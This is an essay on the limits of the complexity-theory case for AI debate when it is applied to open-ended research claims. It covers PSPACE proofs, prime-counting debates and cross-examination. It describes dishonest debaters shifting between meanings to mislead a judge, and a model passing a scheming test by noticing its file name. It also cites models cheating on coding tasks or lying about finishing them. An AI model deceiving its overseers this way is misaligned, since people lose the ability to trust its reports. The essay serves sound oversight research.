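# Limits of the complexity-theory argument for AI debate on open-ended research claims

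## What does the complexity theorem about AI debate prove?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that can work out more than their supervisors can. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be far weaker than either of them, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. The theorem is that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle every yes-or-no question in a very large class called PSPACE, including many that no known method can answer quickly.

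Debate matters for research claims because there is more research than people can check. AI systems now carry out much of the work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Suppose a system reports that a certain alignment agenda (a research programme in that field) will scale, meaning that its methods will keep working on much more capable models. A human reader cannot redo all the work behind the report and has no particular reason to trust the system that wrote it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as computing a function that is hard for people and easier for an AI, such as one from the state of the world to the best action. People who cannot compute the function cannot check the AI's answers by recomputing them. A rival system with an incentive to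 find flaws seems an obvious help, and the theorem is the main theoretical reason to think it might help a great deal.

### The debate game

In a debate, both systems see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge looks at the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. A human judge would get instructions in ordinary language, and Irving and colleagues suggest picking whoever said the most useful true thing.

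The debate happens mainly in training. Developers reward each system for winning, and after training they can use its opening answer without running the rest of the debate. They hope a system that kept losing with false answers will have learned to open with true ones.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and they continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and one debate follows a single path through it. That path can stand in for the tree only because each debater targets the other's weakest point.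 This also means that a debater who changes position midway has to lose. If Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

The board game Go has the same structure. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, because that depends on a huge number of possible continuations, but the beginner can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

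Debate can produce honest answers only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this as their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Their theorem describes an idealised setting in which it holds.

### From quick checks to PSPACE

To make the claim provable, the theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads some text and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Polynomial time is computer scientists' formal stand-in for "feasible". The debaters may compute for as long as they like. The theorem concerns how much H gains from reading their arguments.

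With no debaters, H has to answer the question q unaided, and the problems it can solve make up the class P. If one system gives H some supporting text x, called a witness, H only has to check x, and the problems it can settle this way make up the class NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs.

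A single system can show the judge only what supports its own answer, so in a debate Bob replies to Alice. She offers x, he offers y, and she wins if H accepts the pair. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when there is some x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true. The vacation question has this form if the judge can compare two destinations. Alice then needs a destination that the judge prefers to every rival Bob might name. Each further round puts another quantifier, "for some" (∃) or "for all" (∀), in front of H. Irving and colleagues set out the steps as follows and pair each with the kind of machine-learning training it resembles.

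| Rounds | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …), with n quantifiers | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | the same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE | games of variable length |

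(The paper's abstract says that direct judging answers only NP questions. "Direct" there means judging an answer that somebody else supplies, which is the row with one round. A judge who works alone is at P.)

With a fixed number of rounds, debate stays at some level of the polynomial hierarchy. It reaches PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of that length. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long the computation takes. That can be a very long time, since a machine with only 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ different states before it has to repeat one.

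### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper is that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem. Optimal play means each debater always makes the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find it.

The proof is two sentences long, because nearly all the work lies in an older result that Irving and colleagues take from a textbook. For any PSPACE problem, that result supplies a quick algorithm H and a number of rounds n such that the correct answer to q is "yes" exactly when

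∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

is true. What remains is to read the formula as a game. Alice argues for "yes" and picks the value that follows each ∃. Bob argues for "no" and picks the value that follows each ∀. When they have gone through all the variables, H evaluates the one combination of values that they produced, and its output decides the winner.

For example, suppose x, y and z are each true or false, and H checks that at least one of x and y is true and that y and z differ. Alice sets x to true, Bob chooses y, and Alice then gives z the opposite value to y. H accepts whatever Bob chooses, so the formula ∃x ∀y ∃z H(x, y, z) is true. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could win by copying her value, so the formula for that order of moves is false. The judge looks at one combination of values out of eight, and with 300 variables would still look at only one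 out of about 10⁹⁰.

The game always ends, and it has no draws, chance moves or hidden information. In any such game, one of the two players has a winning strategy. That player is Alice if the formula is true and Bob if it is false. The guarantee is therefore that winning strategies exist for an honest debater with a true claim (*completeness*) and for a good enough opponent of a debater with a false claim (*soundness*).

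The older result comes from *Alternation* (1981), by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. They studied computers that make two kinds of choices, "existential" ones, which need only one continuation to succeed, and "universal" ones, which need all of them to succeed. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006) explains such a machine as a game between two players, one for each kind of choice. The machine accepts an input if the player making the existential choices has a winning strategy. *Alternation* proves that the problems such machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

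Their proof of one direction uses a technique that practical debate protocols also rely on. Suppose a computation uses S cells of memory. The memory can then be in at most c^S different states, for some constant c, so if the computation ever accepts, it can do so within c^S steps. The first player claims that it does. To support this claim, she writes down the state of the memory halfway through. Her opponent chooses which half to dispute. She writes down the state at the middle of that half, he chooses again, and so on. Reducing c^S steps to a single step this way takes a number of rounds proportional to S. Writing each state takes time proportional to S, so the whole exchange takes time proportional to S². The single remaining step is easy to check.

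In the other direction, an ordinary computer can work out who wins a game of polynomial length by searching the tree of possible plays one branch at a time and storing only its current position. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. So debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can't decide any problem outside PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) refines the bound on the judge's effort. It reports that it is enough for the judge to inspect only part of the transcript, at a number of places that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The exact result is for PSPACE/poly, a variant of PSPACE that allows some extra fixed information for each input length. The debaters still have unlimited computation.

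### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. If the limit is 16, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The right answer is therefore 6, but Alice claims 7.

The rules oblige her to say how many of her primes lie in the lower half, from 1 to 8. She answers 4, which is correct. By subtraction she has now claimed 3 primes between 9 and 16, where there are only 2. Bob picks that half, and the debate might continue like this:

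| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, so 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, so 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, so 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 times 5, and gives the win to Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime in the lower half instead by claiming 5 there, but Bob would then have challenged that half. She can't avoid giving a false count, because her two counts must add up to her total, and if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. If she had said 6 at the start, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

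Every debate of this kind needs a *decomposition* and a *leaf statement*. A decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims and includes a rule for getting the answer to the whole from the answers to the parts. In this game the rule is addition. A leaf statement, such as "15 is prime", is the last and smallest claim the debate reaches, and the judge decides it directly.

Debate saves much more work when the numbers are larger. There are far too many numbers up to 2³⁰⁰ to go through one by one, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The debate takes 300 rounds. The judge does one subtraction in each round and tests a single number for primality at the end, which takes polynomial time.

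The debate exposes the lie only if Bob disputes the half where Alice's count is false. If he had disputed the range from 1 to 8 in the first round, where her count of 4 was correct, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. With a range of 16, Bob can avoid this mistake by counting for himself. With a range of 2³⁰⁰, he needs to know the true counts over enormous ranges, or at least which of Alice's two counts is false. The debate leaves the judge very little to check, but it relies on Bob to find the lie.

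The same protocol works for a long simulation, such as one of a physical system, if a fast algorithm can compute each step. Alice states the final result and the state halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only for deterministic simulations. If every step involves some randomness, a dishonest Alice can choose the random values so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. Fixing the random seed as part of the question solves this problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

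### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is about the refutation of that conjecture with AI in October 2026. If P equalled PSPACE, the judge would not need the debaters, because it could answer all these questions in polynomial time alone. Nobody has proved that the two differ. A proof that P differs from NP would be enough, but Computational Complexity still described that problem as open in December 2026.

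Few researchers worry that P equals PSPACE. The gap between the theorem and a real debate is a more serious problem. Irving and colleagues wrote that the complexity arguments are "analogies only", and that they did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded from the theorem that, in principle, the models and developers' ability to train them might limit what debate can achieve, and the judge's weakness might not matter much.

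The theorem depends on being able to choose the judge to suit the problem. In the prime game, somebody who understood counting wrote the rules in advance, including the rule that the parts must sum to the whole. But with a claim such as "this alignment agenda will scale", the judge is a person, with whatever knowledge and habits that person has, and nobody has written down which smaller claims would settle the large one. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. They left open whether people are above it. They also worried about how to combine several lines of evidence. Their procedure works perfectly where the combining is as simple as addition, but they were unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

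In the last step, H never makes a mistake about whether 15 is prime, but a human judge may well make one about the last statement in a dispute over research. Later theorems deal with this problem only by modelling the judge as a black box that answers single questions (a "human-judgement oracle").

In the formal setting, the question q has a definite answer and contains everything the answer depends on. A claim about how well a research agenda will work on models that do not exist yet may have neither property. Irving and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing facts with a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

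In the paper's one experiment, two debating programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. An honest debater argued for the right digit and a liar for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turns and could not falsify. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of debates if the liar had to name a wrong digit in advance and stick to it, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Every image had a correct label, the debaters could show the decisive evidence, and they could search thousands of continuations before each move with full access to the judge.

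That search approximated optimal play fairly well, but for harder questions such an approximation may be out of reach. Lechner and colleagues object that a winning strategy can exist even if no one can find it. They add that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from facts it has learned and people have not, and that the usual analysis assumes the debaters already know the judge's standards, which they would have to learn in training. They construct cases in which debaters who play against each other cannot learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Irving and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2018. No practical system plays optimally, so the behavior of debaters *near* the optimum matters, and they called their hope that such debaters would still try to be honest "far from a solid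 argument". Some arguments are also obfuscated, meaning they contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, so an honest debater may be sure that something is wrong but unable to show the judge where.

To apply the theorem to a research claim, we therefore have to assume that the claim has a definite answer, that all the relevant facts are available, and that there is a known way to break the claim into smaller statements. We also have to assume that the judge correctly decides the statements that aren't broken down further, and that both debaters play optimally.

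## Is "this alignment agenda will scale" a well-defined claim?

Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and every string is either in the set or not. The question "Is the number of primes up to 2³⁰⁰ even?" has an answer whether or not anyone knows it, and the debater who argues for that answer wins with optimal play, but the theorem gives no guarantee for questions that have no answer.

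Complexity theorists have a way to handle questions that make sense only for some inputs. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (1984) contrasts ordinary decision problems with "promise problems", in which only some of the possible inputs matter. An algorithm for a promise problem has to be right on those inputs and may output anything on the others. A debate about an ill-defined question is like running the algorithm on one of those other inputs. The judge H outputs true or false for any text, so the debate still ends with a winner, and the result looks just like that of a debate that found a real answer.

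### What the sentence leaves open

An agenda is a loose collection of aims and methods that can change a lot while keeping its name. One example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to proxy tasks that it can test on today's models. So "interpretability will scale" could be true of one programme and false of the other.

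The word "scale" is no clearer. In *Scalable AI control*, a blog essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano calls a technique scalable if it will continue to work, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He admits this isn't completely precise. We have to ask what kind of progress the technique can handle, since AI can improve in different ways, and how much extra work it may require, since very few techniques carry over unmodified to a radically different setting. Christiano would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, but not with one that relies on insights nobody has had yet.

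The word "will" is also ambiguous. The sentence can be a forecast about the path that AI progress will actually take, and that claim may be far too easy to satisfy. Christiano guesses that a policy of doing nothing would scale to the progress that actually occurs, because he expects developers to be good at making AI systems do what they want by the time they can build them. He still wants techniques that would work on less favorable paths. So a debater who says that an agenda will scale may mean that things will turn out fine with it, which might also be true without it, or that it would work across a range of possible futures.

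The claim "this alignment agenda will scale" also doesn't specify a required success rate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that other fields have quantitative safety standards. The US requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year. For debate, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the strongest system under supervision is 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, where the Elo scale originated, a player with that advantage wins about ten games for every one they lose. Someone who only wants better-than-even odds could say that debate scales this far, but a reactor regulator would not.

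### Four sharper versions

To remove the ambiguity, let A be the agenda's training method as some document fixes it on a given date, and let r(m) be the rate at which a model m misbehaves harmfully on a stated set of tasks. M(A, C) is the set of models trained with A up to capability level C, on some agreed measure of capability. E(A) is the set of affordable extensions of A, including A itself. V is the expected value of giving the next grant to an agenda, and K is the evidence available. The sentence could then mean any of these:

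| Version | Logical form | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Every model up to level C trained this way misbehaves harmfully at less than a stated rate ε | ∀m ∈ M(A, C): r(m) < ε | One such model with a rate of ε or more |
| (b) Some affordable extension of the method achieves (a) | ∃A′ ∈ E(A) ∀m ∈ M(A′, C): r(m) < ε | A failing model for every affordable extension |
| (c) The agenda is a better use of the next grant than a named rival R | V(A) > V(R) | An argument that the grant would do at least as much good if R got it |
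| (d) The probability of (a) exceeds 90% | P((a), given K) > 0.9 | An argument that K supports 90% or less |

Suppose ε is one in a thousand, and a lab trains a model below level C with this method and finds that it sabotages one task in fifty. Version (a) is then false. Version (b) may still be true, because an extra stage of training might fix the problem. To refute (b), someone would have to rule out every fix within the budget, which nobody can do without knowing how large the budget is and what counts as an extension. If an extension can include any method invented later, (b) is true of every agenda, even doing nothing, as long as some method within the budget works.

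The truth of the other two versions can also differ from that of (a). A careful forecaster who gives 95% to each of twenty claims like (a) should expect one of them to be false, so (d) can be true when (a) is false. Version (c) depends on what the money would change. An agenda with a 20% chance of success may deserve the next grant if its rival has a 5% chance and both are short of staff, while one that is nearly certain to succeed may not deserve the grant if it already has all the money it can use.

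### Sliding between versions

If nobody has said which version of the claim is under debate, a dishonest debater can switch between them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how this happened in debates between people at OpenAI in late 2019. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less than either had to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but free-form debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question or pretend not to understand it.

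The team then made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and pick one to argue about in the next round. This made ambiguity the main problem. A typical dishonest argument was that X is true and X implies Y, so Y is true. X was true on a weak reading but implied Y only on a stronger reading, which was false.

Alice can do the same with the scaling claim. She argues first that the agenda scales, and second that if it scales, the next model trained with it is safe to release. Bob knows about the model that sabotaged one task in fifty. If he uses it to attack her first step, Alice says she meant (b), and that an extra stage of training would deal with such models. If he attacks her second step because nobody has built this extra stage, she says she meant (a), which does imply safety. No single reading makes both steps sound. But a debate follows only one path through the argument,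 so Bob can attack only one step, and Alice has an answer whichever he chooses.

If a phrase had only two readings, Bob could ask Alice which one she meant. Barnes and colleagues worried more about phrases with so many readings that no debater could separate them in the amount of text a judge can read. One such phrase was "the displacement due to the iceberg", from a puzzle about floating ice with an air bubble in it. The iceberg could be the ice alone or the ice with its air, and the displacement could be the volume below the waterline or the effect of the weight. Each choice could change whether a statement was true. "Harmful misbehaviour" is surely more ambiguous. The judge can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do it too.

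### Committing in advance

Irving and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment gives a rough idea of how much this freedom helps a liar, because they played the game both with and without making the liar commit to one wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

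With six pixels, making the liar commit to a claim roughly doubled the improvement from debate, from 15 percentage points to 29.5. With four pixels, it more than tripled the improvement, from 11.5 points to 37. When the honest debater moved first and chose only two of the four pixels, a liar who was free to change its claim held the honest side to 51.0%, hardly better than the judge did alone. An honest debater who knows that the liar is arguing for an 8 can look for pixels that don't fit an 8, but if the liar can switch claims, two pixels can't do much to rule out all nine wrong digits.

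Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so they couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

Committing to a word was enough in this experiment because "8" means the same thing throughout the game. But Alice could commit to the words "this agenda will scale" and still switch between (a) and (b), so she has to commit to a specific meaning.

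### Questioning a saved copy

To get this kind of commitment, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what has happened in the debate since, and quote its answers to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy. For human debaters, the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who waits outside the room and answers from the earlier part of the transcript, but had not tested that version.

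One example is a variant of the prime-counting game. A dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4, and says that 2 of them lie "between 5 and 10". That leaves 3 primes up to 5, which is correct, and the count of 2 also looks correct if the range includes 5. The honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater to define "between" using < and >. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the count of 2 is false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater could have objected that the ranges overlap, so the two counts no longer add up to the total.

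Bob can ask the copy of Alice from when she first said "scales" whether a single model below level C with a misbehaviour rate above ε would make her claim false. If the copy says yes, Bob produces such a model. If it says no, he challenges the inference from scaling to release. If it answers differently when he asks again, he shows the judge both answers. If it refuses to commit, he can quote the refusal as soon as Alice relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this method, though they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

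They also claim that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power nᵏ steps for a question of length n and some constant k. The proof may be exponentially long. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and it contains all of PSPACE.

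The extra reach comes from the same way of removing ambiguity. In the halving protocol for a long computation, Alice writes down the state of the memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large for the transcript, she can only describe it, and she may interpret the description as one state if Bob disputes the first half and as a different state if he disputes the second. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any bit of any state. If the copy's answers are consistent, Alice has in effect committed to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it out. Bob looks for a step where that record breaks the rules, and the judge reads the few bits involved. If the answers are inconsistent, Bob can show this by asking for the same bit several times.

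*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) catalogues such results, including the one for debate with cross-examination. It explains that a person who knew the model was optimal could trust its output on any problem in the class without being able to verify it. The proof for NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Optimal play may also not exist in this game. A debater under cross-examination wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, and the opponent is a copy as well. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot agree on one in secret. They suspected the game has no equilibrium.

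Even if the NEXP result holds, it is still a result about formal languages, as the PSPACE result is. Cross-examination can establish that Alice meant (b), but not what the person who asked the question wanted to know.

### Better answers in place of true ones

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano stopped asking whether claims were true, because some claims are hard to classify as true or false. Their example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. In their revised protocol, the debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better, and each can also propose better answers to the other's subquestions.

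This suits research claims quite well. Suppose Alice and Bob are asked whether the agenda will scale. Alice might say "yes", and Bob might say that it has kept harmful misbehaviour below one in a thousand in every model tested so far, but that nobody has tested it above a certain level. If Bob's answer is accurate, it is better than Alice's for almost any purpose, and the judge can prefer it without deciding whether hers is true.

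The theorem then guarantees something only about the judge's preferences, and only if there is a best answer. If the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, no answer is best, and whoever answers last can win. A judge who values precision in one comparison and practical usefulness in the next could easily have circular preferences like these.

Some options may not be comparable. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward Alice if she successfully defends the claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank with confidence. The same answer may often be right for (c), when two agendas address different dangers. But the judge has to be careful, because debate is useless if the winning strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but might not notice if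 debaters did so too rarely.

### Does the sharper claim still serve the decision?

Much of this trouble goes away if people make the claim precise before the debate begins. Once they have fixed A, C, ε, the tasks and the set of models, (a) is either true or false. Barnes and colleagues similarly tried to choose physics questions with clearly one right answer for anyone who understood the problem. Ambiguity still caused them serious problems, because when they tried to construct the dishonest argument for several of these questions, they found a reasonable case for a different answer.

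But the sharpened claim may no longer be the one that matters. A lab deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether (a) holds for that model on the tasks its users will set. A funder needs to know whether (c) holds, since knowing that (a) holds for every existing model may not show where to send the next grant. The 51.7% estimate for debate is precise, but no one can tell from it whether more work on debate is worth paying for.

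Interpretability researchers are having a version of this argument now. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a dispute between a pragmatic camp, which grounds its work in measurable safety tasks, and an ambitious camp, which wants to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up. It sees merit in both. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* contends that a field cannot judge its progress by both understanding and measured results, because "the metric one eats the other". The post offers no measurements, but the worry seems to carry over to debate. Training rewards debaters for winning on the claim as written, so they gain nothing by pointing out that a different claim should have been debated.

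This is a reason to be careful about sharpening, and I don't think it is a reason to avoid it.

A sharp claim needs a second claim to connect it to the decision, such as "if misbehaviour stays below one in a thousand up to level C, the agenda deserves the grant". Debaters can argue about this second claim too. Barnes and Christiano added a similar question to every round, asking which overall answer is better given the answers so far. This lets a debater attack a misleading implication even when everything the opponent has said is true. But the connecting claim is usually about as vague as the original claim that the agenda will scale, and it involves values as well as facts. At best, the theorem covers the sharp claim, and the judge has to rely on their own opinion to connect it to the decision.

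Somebody also has to choose the wording. *adversarial collaboration dispute protocol* describes how the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig handled a dispute that was partly about the meaning of "and". People often rate a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone. Kahneman attributed this to a mental shortcut, and Hertwig to people reading "and" in a sense the experimenters hadn't intended. They ran a joint research project, which made sense because both wanted to resolve the disagreement. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no common interest like this, since any wording that helps one hurts the other. The people who will act on the answer therefore have to settle the wording themselves, preferably before they know which side it favors.

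## Does a debate contain the facts that would settle the claim?

People can word a claim precisely and still lack the facts they need to judge it. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because the question q contains everything its answer depends on, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge is that they can calculate more.

Lechner and colleagues doubt that real AI systems will be ahead of people mainly in this way. They base this on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a (quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically possible computer. If the thesis is true, even a very capable AI probably can't solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system seems to solve such problems, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold does, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Facts learned this way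 aren't part of q, so a debater who relies on them needs some way to show them to the judge.

### A coin that nobody reveals

Irving and colleagues faced this problem with questions too large for a person to read. For example, the question "Does this picture of the sky support cosmic inflation?" might come with a 10-gigapixel image. They proposed letting the debaters reveal small parts of the image, but this works only if a debater cannot fake those parts. Otherwise the judge cannot tell from the debate who is right, as in a debate about a coin toss whose result nobody reveals.

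That debate cannot establish how the coin landed, because the judge follows the same rules and the debaters can make the same statements, including "I saw it land heads", whether it landed heads or tails. Any strategy that wins for "heads" in one case therefore also wins for "heads" in the other. The debate gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Extra rounds or a better judge would not help, even if the debaters saw the coin.

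If the debaters can reveal evidence, they may need very little of it. In another game that Irving and colleagues designed, two people see a photo of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge a single pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about one pixel, which she reveals. Irving and colleagues played this informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. The main deterrent to lying about a colour is the threat that the opponent will reveal a pixel to disprove it.

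The facts that would settle whether an agenda will scale don't exist yet. Version (a) of the claim, that every model up to level C trained this way rarely misbehaves, covers models that nobody has built, so nobody has measured their behavior. Training is itself a computation, so the theorem arguably covers its result once the code, the data and the random seed are fixed, but nobody can yet write down the data or the future users' requests. The debaters could in principle split the training run in half, as they would any long simulation, but they would need to know the state of the network halfway through a run that nobody has carried out.

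Without the facts that would settle the claim, Alice can describe a plausible future in which the method holds up, and Bob can reply with an equally plausible one in which it fails. Irving and colleagues discuss this kind of reply for simulations that involve chance. A second plausible outcome is evidence that examples cannot settle the question, but a dishonest debater might also offer one in reply to a reasonable forecast.

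### Measuring alignment through proxies

Some of the facts may still be missing after a lab has built the model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because developers would have to put it where it could cause serious harm and watch whether it did. Researchers instead study proxies, including tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the advanced AI. People who work on making AI more capable have an easier time, because they can usually train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again.

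Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how a proxy can go wrong. An AI research agent might save a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file named scheming_test.py. The model under test could read the name and behave well for that reason. A debate could catch this mistake, because Bob only has to point to the file name. If the test had no such mistake and the model behaved well, the debaters could still disagree about whether it would do the same with real power. That dispute would be much harder to resolve, because no file in the lab contains the answer.

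Researchers in other fields have been able to wait for later results to correct their mistakes. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The delay did little damage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely wait, since a lab that relies on an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

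*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people. Developers of an AI that makes money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, starting with a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the valuation of a whole company. Even an irresponsible firm could learn from several failures. With alignment, nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust it. Developers could instead reward research that looks good to human reviewers, which is safer, but that research can still be wrong.

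This argument is about harms too serious to cause deliberately in a test, but much ordinary misbehaviour is easy to count. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. If the scaling claim is about such cheating in existing models, a lab can measure it.

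### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. He includes mathematics in normal science because people are good at checking it. In "conceptual research", they can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

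Carlsmith categorizes research by the checks available, not by how much original thought it took. Einstein's relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Forecasting the distant future does count, because people need to evaluate the forecast before the outcome is known. He thinks people have a much weaker record in conceptual research, where even experts persistently disagree.

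The versions of the scaling claim fall roughly as follows:

| Version | What people can do before they have to decide | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Low misbehaviour, for existing models and tasks that are safe to stage | Measure the rate and compare it with the limit | Number-go-up |
| (a) Low misbehaviour, for models nobody has built | Argue from results on existing models | Conceptual |
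| (b) Some affordable extension works | Test the extensions that somebody has devised and argue about the rest | Normal science for the tests, conceptual for the rest |
| (c) Better use of the next grant than a rival | Compare track records and argue about what each grant would change | Mostly conceptual |
| (d) Probability above 90% | Check the forecaster's record on earlier claims and argue about this one | Number-go-up for the record, conceptual for the claim |

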